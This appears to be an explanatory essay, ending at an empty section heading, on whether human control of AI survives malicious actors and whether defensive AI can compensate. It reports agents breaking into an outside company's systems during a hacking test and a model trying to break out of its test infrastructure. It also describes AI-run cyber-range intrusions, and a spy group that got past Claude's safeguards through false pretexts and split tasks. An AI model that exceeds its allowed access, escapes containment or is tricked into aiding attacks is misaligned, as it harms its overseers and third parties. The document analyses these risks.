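# Can humans keep control of advanced AI when malicious actors have it too, and can defensive AI systems make up the difference?

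## What human control means, and who the malicious actors are

Human control of artificial intelligence is the ability of people to direct an AI system, correct it and stop it. Much of the research on it concerns how one developer can build one system that does what the developer intended. Some writers argue that even if developers succeed, control would fail because someone malicious will eventually obtain a powerful system, remove its protections and use it. One reply is that other AI systems, called *countervailing AI*, could offset the hostile ones by defending against them, watching them or competing with them. Countervailing systems that protect targets, for example by finding and fixing flaws in software, are called *defensive AI*.

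The debate is hard to follow partly because people use "control" to mean several different things. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also called for international safeguards, including protection against access by bad actors, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. A government could meet either demand while failing completely to meet the other.

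### Three senses of control

*Operator control* is the ability of whoever runs a system to direct and stop it. The operator may be a company, a government ministry or an individual with a laptop.

*Societal control* is a society's ability to prevent every operator from doing serious harm. This is difficult because one operator with a powerful enough system might do damage that all the others cannot undo by behaving well.

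*Escape* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this "loss of control". Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape.

A perfectly obedient model does whatever its user asks and stops immediately when told to. It would find every way into a hospital's network for the hospital's security engineer, and it would do the same for a ransomware gang. Operator control is complete in both cases, but societal control has weakened because the gang now has expert help it could never have hired, and making the model more obedient would only make it more useful to the gang.

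Real models have moved some way towards this picture. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on very hard hacking tasks where the model could try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, in a simulated environment, so they are modest evidence. If the results are right, Astra is easier for its operator to control than Sol was. But it is also a far better hacker, so it is more dangerous to everyone else when its operator is malicious.

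*Misuse* is harm done by an AI system that is doing what its user wants, as in the gang's attack on the hospital. *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. In an example of misalignment from July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. No malicious user had asked for that. Operator control had lapsed, but OpenAI could still contain the agents, so nothing had escaped in the sense above. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation around it. It has since organised its protections around the distinction between misuse and misalignment, with one set against malicious users and another against unauthorised actions by the model.

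Misuse and escape can overlap, since someone could instruct a system to free itself from all human direction, and it might succeed.

### Who the malicious actors are

A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends to use AI to cause serious harm. Such an actor's resources determine what it can attempt, and its aims determine what might deter it. People who discuss "bad actors" in general tend to overlook how aims affect deterrence.

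Lone individuals are the most numerous malicious actors and the poorest. Their motives range from grievance to a wish to kill as many people as possible, and lack of skill has usually held them back. A model that supplies skill therefore helps them more than it helps any other malicious actor. This concern already affects how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

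Criminals want money. They are organised and have some expertise. They need working banks and victims who can pay, which gives them a reason to stop short of catastrophe but little reason to be careful. Terrorist groups have political or religious aims, and some seek mass casualties, but they tend to be short of technical staff.

Of the malicious actors, states have the most resources, including professional hackers. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects repeated AI-powered attacks on the country's infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. States also have the most to lose. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the security executive Kevin Mandia thought fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from seriously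 targeting critical infrastructure. But a country can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. When an attack that appeared to involve AI tools disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the government did not disclose who was responsible.

Insiders are people who work for an AI developer, or for a firm that hosts or tests its models. An insider with no money or organisation may still be the most dangerous of the malicious actors, because developers and testers routinely run models with the protections switched off, and some of their staff need access to those models.

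The last group is people who want AI to take over, either because they think machines would be worthy successors or because they hate humanity. Very few of them may have the skill to act on it. They matter because a threat of retaliation would do little to deter someone who wants everyone to lose, and because they are the only group that would deliberately try to help an AI escape, giving up their own operator control over it.

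### How they could obtain a capable model

The simplest way for a malicious actor to use advanced AI is through an ordinary account. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and most people use one through its developer's own service. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, including trained refusals, filters, and limits on who may use which functions. They deliberately restrict operator control, because the developer has set up the model to refuse some users' instructions.

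Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or breaking it into smaller steps. On OpenAI's own set of hacking requests written to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, though automated filters provide a further layer of protection. OpenAI also planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later, which gives attackers a reason to impersonate approved users. Axios reported a warning that attackers were likely to use open-source models, or to access general ones with stolen credentials.

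Malicious actors need no such trickery to use an *open-weight model*. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what they do with it. Open models lag behind the most capable models, which gives some protection. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its availability to malicious actors. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects hacking ability like Astra's to reach open models during 2027.

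Theft means copying a closed model's parameters from its developer's computers. The thief escapes the filters and monitoring, which run on the developer's systems, and can then train the model to stop refusing requests.

The remaining route is to build a model from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. The table gives a rough judgement of who could take each route. People who want AI to take over could be in any row.

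| Actor | Ordinary account | Open weights | Theft | Training a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Yes, with safeguards on | Yes | Very unlikely | No |
| Criminal group | Yes, including stolen accounts | Yes | Possible, or by purchase from a thief | No |
| Terrorist group | Yes, at some risk of detection | Yes | Unlikely without a sympathetic insider | No, unless a state pays |
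| State | Yes, through front companies | Yes | The most capable outside thief | Yes, for the richest |
| Insider | Yes, sometimes with safeguards off | Yes | Easiest of all | Only by tampering with the employer's |

Running a model costs far less than training one. In the most demanding of the tests described below, a successful attack cost a median of $168 in computing, which a lone individual can afford. Lack of access to an unguarded model therefore keeps the strongest attack tools from most malicious actors, which is why so much of the debate is about safeguards, publication and theft.

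How much harm malicious actors can do with advanced AI depends partly on how well their targets can defend themselves. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and a *patch* is the change that removes it. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on an AI search that finds a vulnerability. If the software's maker can find and patch the same flaw for $500, defence has the advantage. But if ten thousand hospitals must each pay an engineer to install the patch, defence loses that advantage. Harm also depends on the *exposure window*, the period in which attackers have a capability and defences against it are not yet in place. When Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence, it was still uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

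### What the tests of 2026 found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

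By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges were easy targets because the attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

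So AISI spent five months on a harder test, "Zero Energy", which simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to seize administrative control of the research network and gave them no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive wrote, as quoted in News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The five hours in that headline appears to be the best run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, at the $168 mentioned above.

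The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these results. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured what someone who stole the models could do, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI nevertheless described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems fair for what the models can do once inside an unwatched network, where better tools or a bigger budget would probably help them further. It is much less clear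 for breaking in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Haigh did not think the test proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

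On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, the first time it had done so for any model. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of the sealed compartment in which a hardened browser runs web pages, and could then run commands on the computer itself. On a hardened operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the machine.

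Outside evaluators do not entirely agree. AISI's researchers thought that Zero Energy supported the Critical designation for both Astra models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on evasion, about the same as Sol's 51%. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "hardened". There is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws, but little evidence that it can complete an attack while competent people are watching.

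Even so, societal control becomes urgent when malicious actors can do this much with a model. There are four main positions on whether that control can last.

- Pessimists about control hold that it cannot, because some malicious actor will sooner or later run a powerful model without safeguards, and one may be enough.
- Supporters of countervailing AI reply that defenders will have AI too, usually more of it and earlier, and can use it to protect targets and to catch or outcompete hostile systems.
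- Supporters of restricted access want to keep the most dangerous models out of malicious hands, or at least to delay their arrival until defences are ready.
- Sceptics of countervailing AI doubt that good systems will stop bad ones, since attack may be cheaper than defence and AI systems may even collude, cooperating with one another against the people they are meant to serve.

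## The case that malicious actors make human control unachievable

Pessimists about control can accept that developers will one day build models that do exactly what their operators ask, but they worry about who those operators will be. Their argument has five premises.

1. Advanced AI will let a small group, or even one person, do catastrophic harm.
2. Some people want to do such harm.
3. Some of those people will obtain a system that is capable of it.
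4. Safeguards do not bind someone who holds a model's *weights*, another name for its trained parameters.
5. One success is enough.

If all five are true, societal control eventually fails, however well everyone else behaves. But the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

### How well the premises hold up

Some people have wanted mass death and worked towards it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the examples of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice the *apocalyptic residual*, and he finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a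 world of eight billion. That figure is a guess, and someone who would use such a weapon if they had one may never spend years trying to build it.

Criminals already trade in access to capable AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found underground shops selling the use of frontier models, and of models with their safeguards defeated, for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The access comes from companies' hacked cloud accounts, where fraudulent charges reached $1 million in the worst cases before the abuse stopped. A provider can cut off this rented access, but it could not cut off a model whose weights were on the buyer's own computer.

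Safeguards do not bind someone who holds the model's weights, almost by definition. But a thief still needs computers to run the model. A biological attack also needs a laboratory and materials, and a hacking attack needs a target with a flaw. Pessimists sometimes move from saying that the safeguards are gone to the much bigger claim that nothing stands in the way.

The other two premises, that AI will make catastrophe possible for a few people and that one success is enough, have to be judged together. Bostrom points out that a technology can threaten civilisation either by making moderate harm extremely easy or by making extreme harm moderately easy. He imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make one bulky nuclear bomb in a year, and most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one success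 would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The pessimist's case depends heavily on which harm is meant. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of AISI's simulated research firm shows that a model can do serious damage to a company. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Nobody has shown that any existing model would let a small group cause harm on that scale. The first premise is therefore a forecast, and evidence about ransomware or espionage supports it only indirectly.

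### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" gives the argument its strongest form, although AI is only one of the technologies it mentions. It begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks it was luck that these are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

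In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard might have tried to keep his discovery secret, but he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should keep quiet, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the expelled students would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, though some people would have hidden theirs. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and the authorities punish possession of forbidden materials with measures such as execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined too far for anyone to build another bomb.

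He generalises from this to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Three things define that condition:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
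- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, so that many actors pursue their own interests and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Nobody can take back the easy bomb once it is out, and the same is true of an open-weight model. But a model that finds flaws in software can also help fix them, whereas a bomb made from glass and a battery is no use for stopping other such bombs. Bostrom allows for this difference. He says a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. He doubts this is enough if destruction permanently keeps its advantage over protection.

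Bostrom considers four general remedies. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and, in his view, itself catastrophic, though holding back particular technologies may be worthwhile. Changing people's motives would do little. He estimates that the risk would fall by only 5% or 10% if we halved the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if it meant great harm to themselves.

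That estimate depends on how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation with a new technology, which nobody knows. The number might be one, a hundred or ten thousand, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span five powers of ten, halving the number of attackers prevents about 6% of the disasters.

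That leaves policing and world government. Threats of punishment do not deter people who accept their own destruction, so the police would have to catch nearly every plotter before they act. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

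Every country would have to take part in the surveillance. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Someone would need the power to compel it. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush everyone else, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these risks. He also does not think governments can safely wait until the danger is obvious, because the system would take many years to build and they might get only hours or days of warning.

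Bostrom's conclusion is milder than the pessimists'. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he thinks societies could keep control if they made very large sacrifices. To conclude that control is unachievable, pessimists must also argue that governments will not make those sacrifices, or will make them too late. The best evidence for this is nuclear disarmament, where decades of effort produced only limited reductions in risk even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. Treaties on AI could easily achieve as little. The pessimists' argument is less clear for policing, because Bostrom thinks states are quickly becoming better able to monitor their own citizens.

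### The arithmetic of many actors

Much of the argument's force comes from the number of possible attackers. Suppose that *n* actors each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that their chances are independent. One particular actor fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

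If 1,000 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If defences stop 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded, each actor's chance drops to 0.001% and the total to about 1%. The table extends the calculation to ten years and to more actors.

| Actors | Share of attempts stopped | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
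|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Pessimists are right that a constant yearly risk of losing control, however small, eventually makes the loss nearly certain. A risk of 1% a year, for example, comes to 63% over a century. A defence that keeps stopping 99% of attacks makes successful ones a hundred times rarer, but a hundredfold increase in the number of capable actors would cancel that gain.

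The argument that malicious actors will cause a catastrophe sooner or later fails if the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks then add up to 2%, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening stays just below that. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that defences will not keep improving faster than attackers multiply.

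The numbers in this argument are also made up. If a thousand actors each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would be one catastrophe a year on average, which has not happened so far. If each had a one in ten million chance per year, the total risk would be 0.01% a year. The absence of catastrophes is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because models with the most dangerous skills have existed for just a few months.

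The least realistic assumption is that the actors succeed or fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 rely on the same stolen model, which gives them no chance of success in nine years out of ten and a 1% chance each in the other year. The average chance per actor is still 0.1% a year, but the risk of at least one catastrophe in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%, because the successes are concentrated in the bad years. This correlation lowers the danger if a single attack would be fatal, and greatly raises it if civilisation could survive one attack but not ten at once.

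One attack can also change the chance of later ones, which the simple formula leaves out. Bostrom expects that after one individual carried out a nuclear attack, the idea would be in everybody's mind and others would follow. A failed attack can have the opposite effect by alerting the police or revealing a flaw that engineers then patch.

Defences can fail together too. If one company's defensive model protects most of the world's hospitals, a trick that beats it in one hospital will probably beat it in the rest. AI also makes it cheap to try again, so a defence that blocks 99% of attempts will stop a smaller share of attackers. An attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts against it will get through at least once 63% of the time. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in AISI's test, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. In practice the attempts would not be independent,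 since a method that has failed once will probably fail again, and the attacker may set off an alarm each time.

### What malicious users have done so far

In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

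The spies got Claude's help without needing its weights, by telling it that they worked for a legitimate security company and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. They also had to check Claude's output, because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic could see the attack and ban the accounts because the attack ran on its own service, whereas nobody would have been monitoring an open-weight model.

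A year later, some attackers needed even less labour. ITPro describes a September 2026 case in which a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud computers and ran a team of AI agents on them. With an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prewritten instructions, the criminal planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

The broadest account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026. The group, which tracks hackers for Google, found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security, the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw the patch removed, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. The group said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without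 a human in the loop".

That phrase applies to the steps from finding a flaw to attacking it. Somebody still had to build exploit_agent, give it access to several AI models and decide what it was for. Comments in Russian on the server described it as a pilot, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google rates the overall threat at "Stage 5", which means that AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to the Greek news story *Google* (enikos.gr, 2026). Other groups use ready-made attack tools, and the person provides a target and an objective, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*.

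The exploit_agent case supports only limited conclusions. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that the system targeted flaws that software makers had already patched, so it threatened only those who had not installed the updates. The server held stolen data, but Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that any of the data came from the system's own attacks. The operator also left the server open for Google to find, and so is probably not among the most skilled.

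Google's evidence that AI can help with *unknown* flaws is older and more limited. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which Google believed someone had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attacker had planned to use the attack widely, and Google thought it might have prevented this by discovering the plan.

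Other attackers are adopting AI quickly. In mid-November the FBI warned that since at least August hackers had used ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated security testing, against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Help Net Security also reports that hackers who appeared to be North Korean broke into cryptocurrency firms and changed Claude Code's settings so that a developer who started the program would unknowingly download a back door. Google thinks today's automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch, but it expects that to change.

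These cases support two of the premises well: malicious people do obtain capable models, and safeguards often fail to stop them even when the developer still holds the weights. They give little support to the claim that such people can or will cause a catastrophe. The attackers with identifiable motives wanted money or secrets, and as far as anyone knows, none belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the people who want mass destruction. That may be because such people are rare and the technology is new. For now, we can only infer from their history with other weapons that they would use AI for this purpose.

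### Whether control is impossible in principle

Other pessimists think human control is unachievable even without malicious actors. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control sufficiently advanced AI, whatever their intentions. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, because he expects that humanity will eventually have to face it as technology advances. He concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which he thinks is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

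Part of Yampolskiy's argument is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem is. That is a fair complaint about the field, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that calling safe AI impossible in theory is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute.

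The other difficulty is that he wants a guarantee of complete safety, which people have never had for aircraft or dams. He would answer that a dam cannot kill everyone. That is a reasonable answer for a system that could, but then the conclusion is that such a system will always carry some risk. An argument about guarantees cannot establish whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion, a difference that matters enormously in practice.

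Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offered something closer to a mathematical proof in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They relied on the *halting problem*, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harmful AI would do what Turing had proved impossible.

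1. Suppose there is a checker that can examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, which is harmless in itself, and write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* finishes. If *T* runs for ever, it never gets to the harmful part.
4. By saying whether the new program is harmful, the checker would also reveal whether *T* finishes. It could do this for every *T*, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker can exist.

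The proof is sound, but it shows only that no checker can be right about *every* program, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A checker that can answer "I don't know" can still be right about many programs, and a cautious developer can refuse to run any program it doesn't clear. Yampolskiy accepts that a simple, unchanging program that plays noughts and crosses is fully verifiable and controllable. Engineers have gone much further and proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. They didn't have to solve the halting problem because they wrote seL4 with the proof in mind.

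This reply leaves open the possibility of controllable AI but doesn't show that anyone can build it. A frontier model is a huge set of numbers produced by training, and it wasn't designed to be provable. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "harm to people" to check it against either. Developers rely on tests instead, which can miss problems. These serious obstacles come from how people currently build AI and have little to do with Turing's theorem. A verifiable design also wouldn't stop a malicious actor from running an unverified one.

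### What each version implies for defensive AI

The claim that malicious people will misuse AI and the claim that nobody can control it have opposite implications for defence, though they often appear together as if they supported each other. If nobody can control advanced AI, nobody can control a defensive system as capable as the attacker's, and building one only adds to the danger. Yampolskiy draws a similar conclusion when he writes that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, although he does not argue for it there. The sensible policy would then be to build no such system. Bostrom's panopticon would face the same problem, since it relies on AI to watch everybody.

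If misuse is the only problem, AI does what its operators want, whether they are a hospital's security engineers or a ransomware gang. Defenders can then use it without fearing it, and the outcome depends on who has better systems, who gets them first and whether attack takes fewer resources than defence. Pessimists may still be right about the outcome, but they have to base their case on those factors.

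A pessimist can argue that either AI is uncontrollable and escapes, or it is controllable and someone uses it to destroy us. This argument is stronger than either claim alone, but it treats control as all or nothing. A system that follows instructions 99% of the time falls between those extremes, and it could still find and fix many flaws.

Partial control of AI favours some attackers over defenders. A defensive system that shuts down a hospital by mistake causes the harm it was meant to prevent, so its operators have to restrict it and check what it does. A criminal gang needs some control too, because victims stop paying if the gang cannot restore their files. An attacker who wants to harm everyone needs almost none, and can run a powerful but unreliable system that no responsible defender would switch on.

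## The case for countervailing AI systems

If a thousand people who want to do harm get AI, so will many millions who do not, including the people who run hospitals, banks and power stations. Supporters of countervailing AI think this majority can use its own AI systems to hold off the attackers. They can accept that some malicious actor will eventually run a powerful model without safeguards and still deny that one such actor could overcome these defenses.

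They agree on little else. Some want AI in everyone's hands, while one proposal would have a single machine watching the whole planet.

### AI in everyone's hands

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made an argument of this kind when they announced OpenAI in December 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether sharing powerful AI would make it more dangerous. Musk answered that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have its powers alone. Altman said that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if "Dr. Evil" got hold of it.

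Altman's comparison depends on individuals having roughly equal power. The police can contain a murderer because the murderer is about as strong as a police officer. If one developer's model quickly became far more capable than the rest, a billion people with last year's model might be unable to stop whoever controlled it.

OpenAI's founders saw the difficulty within weeks. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. If AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computers. Musk replied "Yup", according to emails that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI now restricts GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions, which is a large departure from its founding argument.

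As Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun kept defending the wide distribution of AI. He argued that if someone built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, better AI on the other side would take it down, much as police forces and armies deal with dangerous people. He also expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he wanted open-weight models so that a few companies would not control all of those assistants.

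LeCun's version is more plausible because it relies on well-equipped institutions and not just on a large number of well-meaning users. To protect a water company, for example, someone has to use a capable system on the company's software, with permission to change it, before an attacker reaches it. A million people using AI to write emails don't provide that protection. The comparison with the police also leaves out the question of whether the people with good AI would have the legal authority to act, since police officers have powers that ordinary citizens lack.

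### Rivals that report one another

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin also wants to divide power, but he thinks the division needs rules. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that powerful people have only ever been restrained, imperfectly, by rivals holding each other to account, as lawyers, companies and scientists do. He thinks humans will soon be too slow to follow what AI systems are doing, so he would reward AI systems for catching one another misbehaving.

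That requires knowing which system did what. A program can copy itself, divide, and run in a hundred places at once, which makes it hard to punish. Brin thinks most people picture AI as the property of a few companies and governments, as an endlessly spreading mass of copies, or as one machine that has absorbed everything. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. None of them contains separate individuals with something to lose, so he proposes to create some:

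- Every AI above a certain level of ability would keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. The kernel is like the driving licence in a wallet. Customers and rival AIs could query it to check whom they were dealing with.
- A less capable AI would need a more capable one, with a kernel of its own, to vouch for it.
- An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to define every kind of misconduct in advance.
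- People, institutions and other AIs would refuse to do business with any system that failed the check. Brin expects such refusals to spread much faster than parliaments can legislate.

He prefers hardware to a purely digital identity because a cleverer AI might learn to forge a digital one. He has the same worry about blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. An AI could lose its kernel through a court case or because the computer's owner disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, offer a reformed version of itself or live as an outlaw.

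In a post on his blog, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) added that AIs that grow more capable and behave well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that the competitors stay roughly equal. He admitted this part could be tricky. When a reader warned that competition among AIs could become an arms race and would need rules and referees, he agreed entirely. He also assumes that some AI will cheat. He doesn't know whether the scheme will work, but in WIRED he called it "the only thing that possibly can".

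Brin holds that AIs controlled by a corporation or a politburo cannot be real rivals, so his scheme would require the most capable systems to be largely independent of their owners. He would give up much of the operators' control in the hope of gaining societal control, a trade that will frighten anyone whose main worry is misalignment.

Brin's proposal is also weakest against the malicious actors who matter most. Exclusion hurts a system that needs customers, but someone who runs an altered open-weight model on their own computer and doesn't need customers has no reason to register it. The registered AIs would then have to detect the attack itself, and the missing licence would not help them much. Rewards for accusations also encourage false ones, so someone has to judge them, and Brin declines to design the court. The arrangement also fails if cooperation is more profitable for the rivals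 than competition.

### Building the defences first

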